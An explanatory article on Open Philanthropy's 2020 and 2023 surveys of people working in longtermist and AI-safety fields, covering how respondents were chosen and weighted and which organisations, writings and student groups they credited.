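# Open Philanthropy's 2020 and 2023 surveys of people in longtermist and AI-safety work

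## Who was surveyed, how and why

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has twice surveyed people who work on AI safety and related problems about how they came to do that work. The first survey, in 2020, received 217 replies. The public figures from the second, in 2023, are based on 329 replies. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety work. 80,000 Hours receives grants from Coefficient Giving.

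Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then to do it. Many of its members are longtermists, who believe that what people do now could affect enormous numbers of future people, and that this should weigh heavily in choosing what to work on. They therefore tend to focus on catastrophes that could cut the future short, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, staff said they had dropped the word from their team names because people can worry about such catastrophes without being longtermists. The team behind the surveys changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

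Capacity-building aims to bring more able people into a field through activities such as student groups, courses, conferences and career advice. It is a large part of the funder's AI work. Asya Bergal (2026) reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the capacity-building team had 11 people, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff, and made over $150 million in grants in 2025.

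The results of such spending are hard to measure, because a student who joins a reading group may take a job in the field four years later, after many other things have also influenced them to do so. Open Philanthropy therefore surveyed people who had already entered the field. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts about the 2020 survey, Eli Rose wrote that the goal was to make better-informed grants to support these people and increase their number. Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, the head of grantmaking in this area, treated the findings as one kind of evidence among several.

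### Choosing whom to invite in 2020

Nobody could take the 2020 survey without an invitation. The typical person Open Philanthropy had in mind met four criteria:

1. The person did, or was interested in doing, "longtermist priority work". This was a loose term for whatever the funder's longtermist staff ranked highly, which in practice mostly meant risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and growing or improving the EA community and its neighbours.
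2. The funder or its advisers thought the person's career had high expected value, meaning that their best guess at the good it would do, averaged over the ways it might go, was large.
3. The person was "recent". The funder's or advisers' estimate of that value had risen a lot since mid-2017, because they had not known of the person before, because the person had only just got involved, or because they had come to think better of someone they already knew.
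4. The person knew EA or "EA-adjacent" ideas well enough, or had close enough ties to the funder or someone else in the community, not to find a long and personal questionnaire strange. The adjacent ideas included work on global catastrophic risks and parts of the thinking of the rationalists, a community interested in reasoning better.

Open Philanthropy gave its advisers two rough tests for whether someone met the second criterion. The first was whether the adviser would personally spend at least a few hours a year to help the person by a substantial but not exceptional amount. The second was whether, if magic were about to bar the person from the field forever, the adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it. Rose expected advisers to interpret the standard in quite different ways, and acknowledged a lot of noise in who was selected.

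Rose and Zabel looked for advisers who knew many people in a given field and whose judgment of people they trusted. The fields included technical AI safety research, applied AI, biosecurity, emerging technologies, s-risks (futures containing suffering on a vast scale) and community-building. The advisers recommended people, and Zabel then adjusted the list based on the opinions of other advisers and staff. The list also included a few people who did not meet all the criteria.

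This procedure selected people whom well-connected people already thought highly of, so someone doing excellent work outside those networks had little chance of an invitation. Rose expected the list to have missed many such people. Some advisers also worked at organisations that respondents would later assess. An adviser at a training programme is likely to know its alumni, who are also the most likely to credit it. Open Philanthropy disclosed this as a possible source of bias but did not estimate its size.

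### Filling in the form

The survey ran from September to November 2020. Open Philanthropy sent invitations by email, where possible from someone the recipient knew, and offered $200 for finishing, which could go to the respondent or to a charity. It had told people to expect the survey to take two hours, but Rose later guessed that the median was closer to three, and length was by far the most common complaint. Even so, 217 of the 242 people invited replied, or about 89%.

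Respondents first wrote a short account of how they had come to this work. They then listed what had most increased the good they expected to do, before rating 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms chosen by Open Philanthropy. Leaders of several of those organisations had commented on the survey's design. Part of the questionnaire was optional, and fewer people answered it. For example, 58% of respondents answered a question about how to attract more people like them.

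Open Philanthropy pointed out that the answers were not anonymous to it, though respondents could send particular remarks through a separate anonymous form. Many respondents worked in fields where Open Philanthropy was a major funder, and the survey asked them to rate both Open Philanthropy and organisations it supported. The instructions encouraged criticism, including criticism based on gut feeling. This probably made criticism easier, but it cannot have removed the awkwardness of criticising a funder directly.

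Non-response is a smaller worry, since only 25 people didn't answer. Rose saw no strong pattern among them, except that people on the fringes of the funder's social network may have been less likely to reply.

Rose and Zabel ran no significance tests and relied mostly on means, medians, graphs and quotations, because no question had more than 217 answers. A commenter under Rose's post objected that each person had rated many items, so the data could support more statistical analysis than one would expect from the number of respondents. The commenter also noted that the survey seemed to have reached a large share of a very small population. If so, chance variation in who was sampled matters less than whom the advisers knew.

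### Putting a number on each career

Even within this selected group, Open Philanthropy thought some careers would do far more good than others. A programme that helped five future leaders of a field might matter more than one that helped twenty people at its margins, and a headcount would not show this. So it gave each respondent a "weight", a number for its best guess at the altruistic value of that person's career from a longtermist point of view.

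Open Philanthropy handled this separately from the invitations, with help from a group called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support and a few other advisers. It went roughly as follows:

1. Staff read the survey responses and pulled out each person's basic résumé and career plans.
2. Advisers commented on the respondents they knew.
3. One adviser, working from those materials, gave a weight to all 217 people. This adviser did not know most of them well and often had to fall back on general expectations.
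4. Other advisers entered their own numbers where they disagreed. Anyone could revise a number later, for instance to defer to a colleague who knew the person better.
5. Staff put the advisers' numbers on a common scale and averaged them for each respondent.

Doubling a person's weight means that the funder expects twice as much good from their career, so one person with weight 2X counts as much as two people with weight X. For example, if nine respondents had weight 20 and a tenth had weight 180, a workshop that helped only the tenth would have helped 10% of respondents by number but 50% by weight. The real weights were similarly lopsided, with most below 100 and a few much larger.

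People who had been in the field longer tended to score higher, because they had had more time to do impressive things and because the advisers knew little about newcomers and so guessed closer to the average for them. The invitation criteria strengthened this pattern. Someone who had been in the field since 2012 but had done nothing to raise the advisers' opinion of them after mid-2017 would usually not have been invited, so most of the veterans in the sample had recently impressed the advisers.

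Rose openly disliked the exercise, which felt "weird and risky", and worried that it would make respondents uncomfortable. The funder kept the numbers within a small group. It gave the same weight to all six respondents who worked at or closely with Open Philanthropy, to avoid ranking its own people. Less than a year after the survey, Rose wrote that some individuals would get meaningfully different weights if the team repeated the exercise.

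When the team dropped everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of respondents and mostly those it knew least about, the main results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but it tests only the low weights, and the few very large ones affect a weighted total most. Readers may also disagree with Open Philanthropy's evaluation of careers, which no check of this kind can settle. Open Philanthropy recommended the weighted results to readers who care about impact on the world and trust that evaluation. Employees of OpenAI, for example, tended to get high weights, and a reader who thinks that work at AI companies makes matters worse would want those weights to be much lower, or negative.

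### The people who answered

The respondents were highly educated and fairly young. According to Open Philanthropy, 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, based on an average of two published rankings. (Adding Berkeley to the list would make it 66%.) A STEM subject had been studied by 68%, counting biology and computer science but not economics; the figure was 75% when respondents were weighted. Of respondents' undergraduate degrees, 7% were from MIT and 8% each were from Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT has well under half as many undergraduates as either.

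Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to pursue. Many fell into an "unsure/unclear" group, which Rose attributed partly to their youth. This group included some people who might never do longtermist work. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest or experience in two or more areas, so Rose used judgment to place them.

Rose often compared the results with those of the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran separately in the same year. Its design was nearly the opposite of Open Philanthropy's. The announcement, *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), gave one public link that anyone could use and another to share, and estimated that the main section would take 20 minutes. About ten times as many people took the EA Survey. It was not strictly private either, since Rethink Priorities shared responses,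 including names, with the Centre for Effective Altruism unless people opted out.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey and the 2019 EA Survey used the same wording to ask people to rate their engagement with EA from 1 to 5, and Open Philanthropy's respondents rated themselves much more engaged. 44% of them had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with roughly 15% in the EA Survey. Similar shares of the two groups had studied science and technology subjects. The 2020 results therefore describe a small and unusually committed part of the EA community, and may not apply to the rest of it.

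### The 2023 round

Much less is public about the second survey. Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team, described the two rounds as similar and in-depth. Respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or were relatively likely to, so 80,000 Hours' description of them as several hundred people "in the field" is slightly too broad. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team wanted to evaluate its past grants and to inform the funder's view of capacity-building as a whole.

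Bergal acknowledged that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that themselves do capacity-building. The worry about advisers in 2020 is stronger here, because an organisation asked for names will tend to supply people it has helped. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have made them think of projects it funded. Bergal wrote that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but did not give the corrections.

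Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a methodology for 2023 like the one for 2020. It has not said how many people it invited, so the response rate is unknown. The selection criteria, the full questionnaire and any payment to respondents are not public either. It is also unclear whether the team weighted careers again, though the published percentages are unweighted shares of the 329 respondents.

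### Who and when the samples miss

Both surveys drew on people who were already in the field or seemed likely to enter it. Rose called this a big limitation of the 2020 data, because it meant they were mostly success stories. Suppose a workshop wins ten people over and puts ten others off for good. Only the first ten could be among the respondents and credit the workshop, so the survey would record its benefit and miss its harm. People who were only partly put off might still be included, so the data can capture some harm. But the data cannot give a success rate for any programme, because they leave out people who attended and then did something else.

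The way Open Philanthropy chose people also limited the period the samples cover. In 2020 it wanted recent arrivals, to learn what organisations had been doing lately. But the median respondent had first encountered EA or related ideas in 2015, and Open Philanthropy estimated that people took two to four years after that to come to its advisers' attention. The EA Survey shows a similar delay. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's account of its method reported that only about a quarter of the EA Survey's most engaged respondents had joined after 2017.

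The mid-2017 cut-off therefore excluded many people with long experience in the field, while the need for a reputation excluded the newest people. Rose estimated, without clean data, that most of the effects in the 2020 survey happened between 2015 and 2018. For the 2023 survey, Bergal gave a range of 2020 to 2022 and warned against treating the survey as current evidence. These periods leave out 2019 and the years after 2022, so a programme that did most of its work then will look weaker in these data than it was.

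## What respondents in 2020 said had helped or hindered them

Open Philanthropy asked its 217 respondents in two ways what had helped them. They first named whatever came to mind, without a list. Later they rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms, which Open Philanthropy called "influences". Each part of the questionnaire produced two measures, and the four measures sometimes gave different results.

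### Answers without a list

In the open-ended part, respondents listed anything from their teenage years onward that had significantly increased the good they expected to do, compared with people who started life with similar abilities and circumstances. Open Philanthropy suggested siblings or school friends as a rough baseline, so someone whose classmates nearly all went to university was not supposed to list university. It also told respondents to consider influences beyond the EA community, and their answers ranged from medical school to "my mom".

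Respondents then chose the four items that had mattered most, their "top factors". About 20 people who had tested an early version of the questionnaire chose five. This produced 867 listings, and an item's score is its share of them. For example, if 26 listings named the same book, the book would score 3%.

Open Philanthropy had to use some judgment in sorting the listings, because people had answered in their own words. It counted both "Finding 80K online" and "80,000 Hours" towards 80,000 Hours, but gave half the credit to the coach when someone named 80,000 Hours' career coaching. Some listings named workshops run jointly by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. Open Philanthropy split the credit for those equally between the two.

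It also counted how many respondents mentioned each item anywhere in the open-ended part, whether or not they put it in their top four. This measure, free-text mentions, uses much more data and can detect things that helped many people moderately, but it counts a passing reference to a blog as much as a page about a life-changing teacher.

### Ratings from a list

For each of the 34 influences, respondents could say that it had helped them slightly, helped them, or helped them a lot. They could also choose one of three matching options for hindrance, or report a neutral effect or no significant interaction. Open Philanthropy converted the three grades of help into 1, 3 and 10 "impact points", and those of hindrance into −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two strongest options at most three times, so no one could give every influence a 10.

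Respondents could also tick more than one option for the same influence, and Open Philanthropy then averaged the values. For example, someone who said a forum had slightly hindered them in one way and helped them in another would add (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point to the forum's total.

Open Philanthropy expressed each total as a percentage of all the points that respondents gave, including points for influences they had written in themselves. In the weighted version, it first multiplied each person's score by that person's weight, its guess at the altruistic value of their career:

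$$\text{weighted share of influence } i = \frac{\sum_r w_r \, s_{ri}}{\sum_j \sum_r w_r \, s_{rj}}$$

Here *w* is the weight of respondent *r*, and *s* is the respondent's score for an influence, after any averaging. The numerator sums the weighted scores for influence *i*, and the denominator sums them for all influences. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the unweighted share.

Weighting respondents can reverse the ranking of influences. Suppose there are only two respondents, Ana with weight 10 and Ben with weight 100, and only two influences, a workshop and a book. The workshop helped Ana a lot and Ben slightly, while the book helped Ana slightly and Ben moderately.

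| | Ana's score | Ben's score | Unweighted points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 | 1 | 11 (73%) | 10 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 200 (39%) |
| Book | 1 | 3 | 4 (27%) | 1 × 10 + 3 × 100 = 310 (61%) |

The workshop ranks well ahead when the two people count equally but behind when Ben's career counts ten times as much as Ana's, even though their experiences are the same in both cases.

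After rating a list of 34 items, respondents named up to three influences with the biggest positive effect on them. The fourth measure is an item's share of these listings, weighted or unweighted. Like top factors, it leaves out moderate effects, but respondents had just worked through the list when they answered. Only 6% of the listings were for things not on the list.

### What respondents credited

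About 45–50% of top-factor listings clearly related to EA or neighbouring ideas and communities. Open Philanthropy got this figure by taking the 38% of listings that named a specific person or one of the 34 influences, adding 11% for vaguer answers such as "EA community", and subtracting a little for people with no connection to EA. Most of the remaining listings were things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament. EA's share is large given that the instructions discouraged respondents from thinking only about the community, but they all knew what the survey was about, which may have brought EA to mind.

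Among the 34 listed influences, organisations received roughly 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and discussion platforms, including local and student groups, 10–20%, depending on the measure. The list didn't include conversations with particular people, so only the open-ended answers allow a comparison with them. In the top-factor listings, organisations received roughly 40%, specific people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and other platforms 10%. By this measure, talking to people mattered about twice as much as reading. Rose noted that some individuals scored as well as whole organisations just by giving advice or making introductions, but cautioned that this result depends on a single measure.

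Rose named seven influences that did well across several measures, in no particular order:

- 80,000 Hours.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), mostly because of its EA Global and EAGx conferences.
- Local and university EA groups.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that has since closed.
- The works of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI.
- The works of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and how to reason well.
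- The works of Peter Singer, a moral philosopher whose arguments for helping distant strangers helped to inspire EA.

OpenAI, CFAR and the discussion site LessWrong formed a second tier. They matched or beat the first group on some measures and did much worse on others.

The list split some related influences into separate rows, which affects these placings. LessWrong had two rows, one for the site before 2017 and one for the site under the team that then took it over. Yudkowsky's writing, much of which first appeared on LessWrong, had its own row. Bostrom's books and the institute he ran were also listed separately. Someone who counts Yudkowsky and LessWrong as one influence would therefore place it higher than the second tier suggests.

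CEA, CFAR and FHI came third, fourth and fifth in the unweighted top-factor listings, but fewer than 16 people listed each of them, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

Rose argued that something is worth knowing even if only five such promising people report it. One commenter wanted more statistical analysis than Rose's small sample seemed to allow, and pointed out that 200 people rating ten things each would supply 2,000 data points. This survey had 217 respondents and 34 influences, so it could have collected up to 7,378 ratings, though respondents could skip influences they had not encountered. Because each person could rate many influences, an analyst could separate the influences that really did well from those that happened to have generous raters. This would help with impact points, but much less with top factors, where most people gave only four answers.

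### OpenAI's high weighted scores

Weighting made only a moderate difference overall. It hardly changed the split of impact points between organisations, works and platforms, though in the top-factor listings the share for works fell slightly and the share for platforms rose slightly. What helped many respondents had usually also helped those with high weights. The clearest exception was OpenAI, which did very well on the weighted list-based measures and substantially worse on the unweighted ones. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact.

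The weighting is somewhat circular. Advisers set the weights partly by looking at people's jobs and career plans, so working at OpenAI could raise someone's weight, which would then multiply the credit they gave OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also thought some of the credit might belong to individuals or small teams inside the company. The survey took place before a group of employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, so it cannot show how they would have rated OpenAI afterwards.

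Impact points put employers and student groups on the same scale, though the two help in different ways. A student group may lead someone into the field, whereas a job at OpenAI is often the work that the person entered the field to do.

### How much the list changed the answers

Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the two measures where respondents saw a list of organisations, and 13th or 15th on the two where they did not. It suggested that readers mostly ignore its high ranking. Respondents may have been crediting it for grants to other organisations on the list, and they knew it would read their answers.

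EA groups, by contrast, came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the weighted measures without a list, but fourth or seventh on the measures with one. Rose reported that respondents to the top-factors question named groups far more often than any of the other 33 influences.

About 20% of the 50 respondents whose answers were examined more closely had contradicted themselves. For example, a respondent might name FHI but not 80,000 Hours as one of the four most important factors in their life, then choose 80,000 Hours over FHI from a shorter list that contained both.

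Open Philanthropy was more suspicious of the answers given with a list, because a person who is asked whether an organisation helped them may, without noticing, answer the easier question of whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten, which would favour influences that are useful but not very memorable. The survey cannot separate these two effects. Courtesy could plausibly explain Open Philanthropy's own result. It is a less plausible explanation for the student groups' result, since nobody had an obvious reason to mark them down. People may simply remember their student group without a reminder.

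Organisations received about 10 percentage points more of the credit when respondents named their top three influences than they did in impact points. Both measures used the same list, so prompting does not explain this difference, and Open Philanthropy said it did not know the cause.

Open Philanthropy advised giving all four measures about equal weight and preferring the weighted versions. This is a reasonable default when it's unclear which measure is best. I would trust an influence's ranking most where all four measures roughly agree, as they do for 80,000 Hours.

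### A flatter spread than expected

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had done more than 100 times as much for respondents as the rest. The best influences received about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and no influence received more than 10% of the total. An equal split among all 34 would have given each about 3%. They concluded that impact was spread more evenly than they had expected.

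The choice of items probably made the spread look narrower than it is. Open Philanthropy drew up the list in advance from things it thought might have mattered, so it was unlikely to include a small project that helped nobody. The list was more complete for major influences. In the open-ended answers, there was no EA-related influence that many people credited but that was missing from the list. The closest was *Wait But Why*, a popular blog, which was important to only a few respondents.

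The scoring also narrows the spread, because "helped a lot" always counts ten times as much as "slightly helped", however large the real difference was. If a summer programme changed the course of one person's life and a newsletter had a small effect on another's, the true ratio might be 1,000 to 1, but the scale would record 10 to 1. Open Philanthropy found no 100-fold pattern on the other three measures either, but those count every mention or listing by the same person equally, so they cannot show how strong an effect was.

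None of the four measures takes account of size or cost. A grantmaker cares a great deal about cost, since an organisation that produces half the benefit on a tenth of the budget may be the better grant. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post from late 2024, reproduced some of Open Philanthropy's estimates of cost per weighted impact point from the 2020 survey:

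| Organisation or programme | Approximate cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers | $9 |
| LessWrong under its new team | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA, including the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

The most expensive of the five organisations cost about 30 times as much per point as the cheapest. That is less than 100 times, but five organisations are too few to settle the question. Their order is more informative. Rose puts CEA in the first tier and LessWrong in the second, but LessWrong's cost per point was about a fifth of CEA's.

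SPARC relied mostly on volunteers, and the estimate leaves out the value of their time. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had an interest in showing this comparison because it was asking readers for money. It did say that the estimates were only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered when making grants.

### Dislike and harm

Respondents reported little harm. For all but a few influences, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the impact points, so leaving them out would barely have changed the results. However, the survey did not include people whom an influence had driven away completely.

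Negative feelings were more common than negative effects. Open Philanthropy asked respondents how they felt about each influence, from very negatively to very positively, and calculated the share of non-neutral answers that were positive. An influence with 30 positive answers, 10 negative and 60 neutral would score 75%. Neutral answers were hard to interpret because this question didn't offer "no significant interaction" as an option, so some people may have chosen "neutral" for things they knew nothing about. Many influences scored 100%, while one, which Open Philanthropy did not name, scored 17%.

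Open Philanthropy classified 10 of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. On average, these drew a larger share of negative feelings than the others, and respondents more often called them a hindrance. But some rationalist organisations and writings scored highly, and one of the low scores came from so few answers that it may have been due to chance. The 17% figure was for an influence outside the rationalist group.

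Open Philanthropy reported this pattern without giving a cause. Familiarity alone would not explain it, because if more people had come across the rationalist items, both positive and negative answers would increase and the share of positive ones would stay about the same. Respondents seem to have been more divided about these items, though Rose noted that some of these items still had a large net benefit.

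### The same question in the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities put a similar question to a much broader group in the same year. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, respondents could choose up to three factors that had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact. The most popular were:

- personal contact with other people in EA (38.7%)
- the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%)
- GiveWell, which recommends charities, mainly in global health (32.1%)
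- EA groups (25.6%)
- EA books (21.5%)
- the 80,000 Hours podcast (20.6%)

The EA Survey figures are percentages of respondents, who could each choose several factors, so they aren't directly comparable with Open Philanthropy's shares of listings or points. The rankings can still be compared, and 80,000 Hours and EA groups ranked high in both surveys. Personal contact came first in the EA Survey, which included it as an option. This is consistent with the large share of top-factor listings that Open Philanthropy's respondents gave to specific people.

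The main difference is GiveWell, which appears in neither of Rose's two tiers. The choice of respondents probably explains this. Open Philanthropy looked for people drawn to longtermist work, and Rethink Priorities found that GiveWell was more popular with less engaged members of the community. Highly engaged members were more likely to choose personal contacts, groups, EA Global and the 80,000 Hours website, so their answers were closer to those of Open Philanthropy's respondents.

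Personal contacts (13.2%) and 80,000 Hours (9.6%) were also the factors that respondents most often said had harmed their involvement in EA. Rethink Priorities thought this was partly because so many people had come across them. 57.5% of respondents said none of the listed factors had harmed their involvement.

Respondents also said how each factor had affected their likelihood of staying in EA over the previous year. For each factor, fewer than 15% of those who had dealt with it said it had made them less likely to stay. Rethink Priorities warned against concluding that these things should reach more people. Those who had left EA were less likely to take the survey, and those who stayed could avoid whatever they expected to dislike. For example, a conference might please almost everyone who chooses to attend but do little for additional people if they were invited.

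## Student groups, first contact and age in the 2020 survey

Rose read each respondent's account of how they first came across EA or related ideas, such as rationality or Bostrom's work on threats to humanity's survival, and tagged the source. Most respondents got one tag, but about 15% got two or three because they couldn't say which source came first or had found several independently at around the same time.

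Personal contact was the most common route, as it was in the 2020 EA Survey. The two surveys compare as follows on three routes:

| First heard through | Open Philanthropy | EA Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | about 26% | 16% |
| A class at school or university | 4% | 2% |
| A podcast | about 2% | about 7% |

The EA Survey allowed only one answer, chosen from a list, so small differences mean little. Rose used the personal contact tag only when the relationship was central to the story. For example, if a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, to someone who then read it all and moved on to LessWrong, Rose credited the book. When Open Philanthropy counted every case in which a friend, partner or relative played any part, the share rose to 36%, or 79 of the 217 respondents. Nobody was named as the introducer by more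 than two people, so these introductions did not depend on a few recruiters.

The difference in podcasts is probably due to timing. Only 3% of EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017 had first heard of EA through a podcast, but Rethink Priorities found that 15.2% of those who got involved in 2020 had. Most of them credited Sam Harris's podcast. Open Philanthropy's sample contained few such recent arrivals, so its 2% figure is weak evidence about podcasts after 2018. The difference in classes may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals given by a commenter overlap, at about 2.1–7.7% for Open Philanthropy's figure and 1.3–2.5% for the EA Survey's. Almost all the classes were university philosophy courses, and two respondents had taken Singer's at Princeton.

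After personal contact, the most common routes in the EA Survey were 80,000 Hours (12.8%) and books, articles or blog posts (9%). A quarter of the survey's respondents reached it through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell to around 8%. This overcorrects, because people who found EA through 80,000 Hours are also more likely to see its links, but it gives some idea of how much recruitment can affect a result. Open Philanthropy published no similar check on its advisers.

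Some sources were better at introducing people than at helping them later. *Wait But Why* introduced about half as many respondents as Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, but few considered the blog important to their path. Other people might have found these ideas without the source they credited. Thirteen respondents, or 6%, had discovered two clusters of ideas separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and later learned that they were connected. Rose thought the true number was much higher, since respondents weren't asked about this.

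Respondents' advice on attracting people like themselves was just as varied. Open Philanthropy reported that 126 people gave advice and that no large group of them favoured one approach. About 90% of respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community, and the average rating was about 7.5 out of 10, though the sample largely missed people who had left the community.

### Would earlier have been better?

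The median respondent first heard of these ideas at 20, and the mean age was about 21. 27% had heard of them by 18 and, according to Rose, 9% had by 16. Weighting respondents did not substantially change the ages. Rethink Priorities found a median age of 24 in the EA Survey, but it asked when people got involved, which can be years after they first hear of the ideas.

Open Philanthropy also asked what the best age would have been, and 82% of respondents answered. The mean and median were both about 16, and three people said age 0 would have been best. These figures are approximate because people answered in their own words and Rose turned the answers into numbers. For example, "in high school" became 16, and six answers such as "the earlier the better" became 12. Leaving out those six raised the mean to 16.3 and the median to 16.5.

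Many respondents wished they had known about EA before university because it would have changed what they studied. Some who would have preferred to hear about it before age 16 were already interested in ethics by then, and a few had been disappointed by how little conventional charitable activities seemed to achieve. Only five people wished they had heard about EA later, by two to four years. Three of them had first heard at 18 or younger, about 6% of everyone who had heard that early.

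These preferences are weak evidence for outreach to teenagers, because the respondents were people who had taken to the ideas. Suppose 100 sixteen-year-olds hear a talk at school. Two are fascinated, and the other 98 forget it or dislike it. Only those two could later turn up in a survey like this one, and both might say that 16 was the perfect age to hear it. Respondents who first heard the ideas at 20 were also guessing how they would have reacted when younger. Someone who was ready for an argument at 20 might have found it dull or frightening at 16, and then paid less attention on hearing it again.

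Rose also noted that respondents may have wanted to seem as if they would always have been sympathetic, or may have remembered their younger selves as thinking more like their present selves. Rose still considered the answers a meaningful reason to think better of high-school outreach. The answers make it plausible that people who would have joined anyway could have chosen more useful degrees if they had heard sooner, but they are much weaker evidence about whether outreach would bring in people who would otherwise never have joined.

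Attempts to teach EA in schools had produced poor results. SHIC, which ran EA workshops for school pupils, sent instructors into schools around Vancouver in 2018. More than half of the pupils attended a single session of about 80 minutes. SHIC then suspended its outreach, though it thought such teaching could work better under the right circumstances. *High School EA Outreach*, a review of several such projects, found surprisingly little measured success.

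*Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* objected that these projects had barely selected their pupils. A few hours of talks would probably do just as little for university students chosen in the same way, whereas groups at top universities can look for interested people among thousands of unusually curious students. The closest equivalents for teenagers were SPARC and ESPR, summer programmes that recruit people who have shown talent in science or mathematics. The objection is fair, and the high-school summer programme that Open Philanthropy described to its respondents was also meant for pupils who were already somewhat engaged.

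Selecting talented students does not guarantee that a programme will succeed, however. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* covered programmes for exceptional teenagers between 2021 and 2024. A 2023 fellowship had disappointing results, and there were some signs that participants had felt overwhelmed, though online fellowships looked more promising. Timing may also be a problem, because a 16-year-old has little time to train and contribute if advanced AI is only a few years away. Bergal, commenting under the name abergal, thought this counted somewhat against work with high-school students, but much less against work with university students, some of whom had started doing useful work within a year.

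### Which groups got the credit

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had dealt with a local group, and they named 66 different groups. Most were based at a university or in a city, and a few were devoted to a topic such as AI safety. Open Philanthropy left out rationalist meetups, which had their own row in the list of influences. It scored each group in roughly the same way as impact points, and then calculated shares of the total for all groups:

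| Groups | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at a top-15 university | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The rows overlap because an Oxford group counts towards the last three and may also be in the first. Subtracting the last row from the one above leaves only about 12% of the unweighted points and 8% of the weighted ones for groups at the other 11 top universities. University groups remained prominent in the 2023 survey, where 25% of respondents named them among their top four influences, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

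These are shares of a total, so a group could score highly by helping a few people a lot or by reaching many people. Respondents were probably a small fraction of each group's members, so a group with 20 satisfied respondents might have had 200 members or 2,000.

Older groups have a large advantage. The groups at the four leading universities had existed for much longer than some of the others, which began in 2016 or later. Open Philanthropy estimated that its advisers took two to four years to notice people, so most respondents would have had to hear of EA by some point between 2016 and 2018. A group founded in 2016 would have had at most two years to reach them, while one founded in 2010 would have had six to eight. The older group could therefore earn several times as many points even if both were equally good each year. The survey favored recent arrivals, which reduces this advantage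 by excluding many people whom the older groups had helped early on.

Weighting probably also favours older groups, because the veterans who tended to get high weights could only have joined groups that existed when they were students. The rise from 44% to 53% for the four leading universities could mean that their groups helped people with more valuable careers, but it could also partly reflect how long those people had been working.

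Many respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that organising had drawn them further into EA. This benefit may not extend to ordinary members, who far outnumber organisers. Someone who starts a group is also likely to be committed already. Organisers probably meet more people in the field too, which would make them more likely to come to an adviser's attention and be invited to take the survey.

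Open Philanthropy's analysts also changed 8 of the 155 ratings after reading the respondent's other answers. In one case, they lowered "helped" to "slightly helped" because the group did not seem a key part of the respondent's story. Eight changes are unlikely to have created the gap between the four leading universities and the rest, but one change could matter for a group that only two or three people had rated.

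### Princeton and MIT

Rose thought the uneven results suggested that there might be, or might once have been, room for much more impact at universities such as Princeton and MIT. Rose reasoned that their students are like those at Harvard and Stanford, so a strong group could achieve similar results.

MIT was already well represented among respondents for its size. Rose pointed out that an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to be in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard and Stanford were closer to Oxford and Cambridge. So the universities whose groups received most of the credit did not produce the most respondents for their size.

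One explanation is that MIT students are unusually receptive to these ideas, in which case a stronger group might have brought in many more. Another is that they were getting involved in other ways, such as through friends or LessWrong, and a group would mostly have taken credit for people who were coming anyway. The survey fits both explanations, but they have opposite implications for a funder deciding whether to pay for an organiser at MIT.

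The advisers' networks could also have affected the comparison. Oxford and Cambridge had a much bigger lead among undergraduates in the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to everyone, than in Open Philanthropy's survey. Rose did not know why. If the advisers had simply favoured those two universities, the lead should have been bigger in Open Philanthropy's survey. Advisers could still have favoured active group members within each university, which would increase the credit given to groups without changing how many respondents had studied there.

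Oxford had a further advantage because FHI and another research centre, the Global Priorities Institute, were based there. Rose thought the two centres had probably drawn respondents to Oxford for graduate study. Some of those respondents may already have been committed to the field when they joined the local group.

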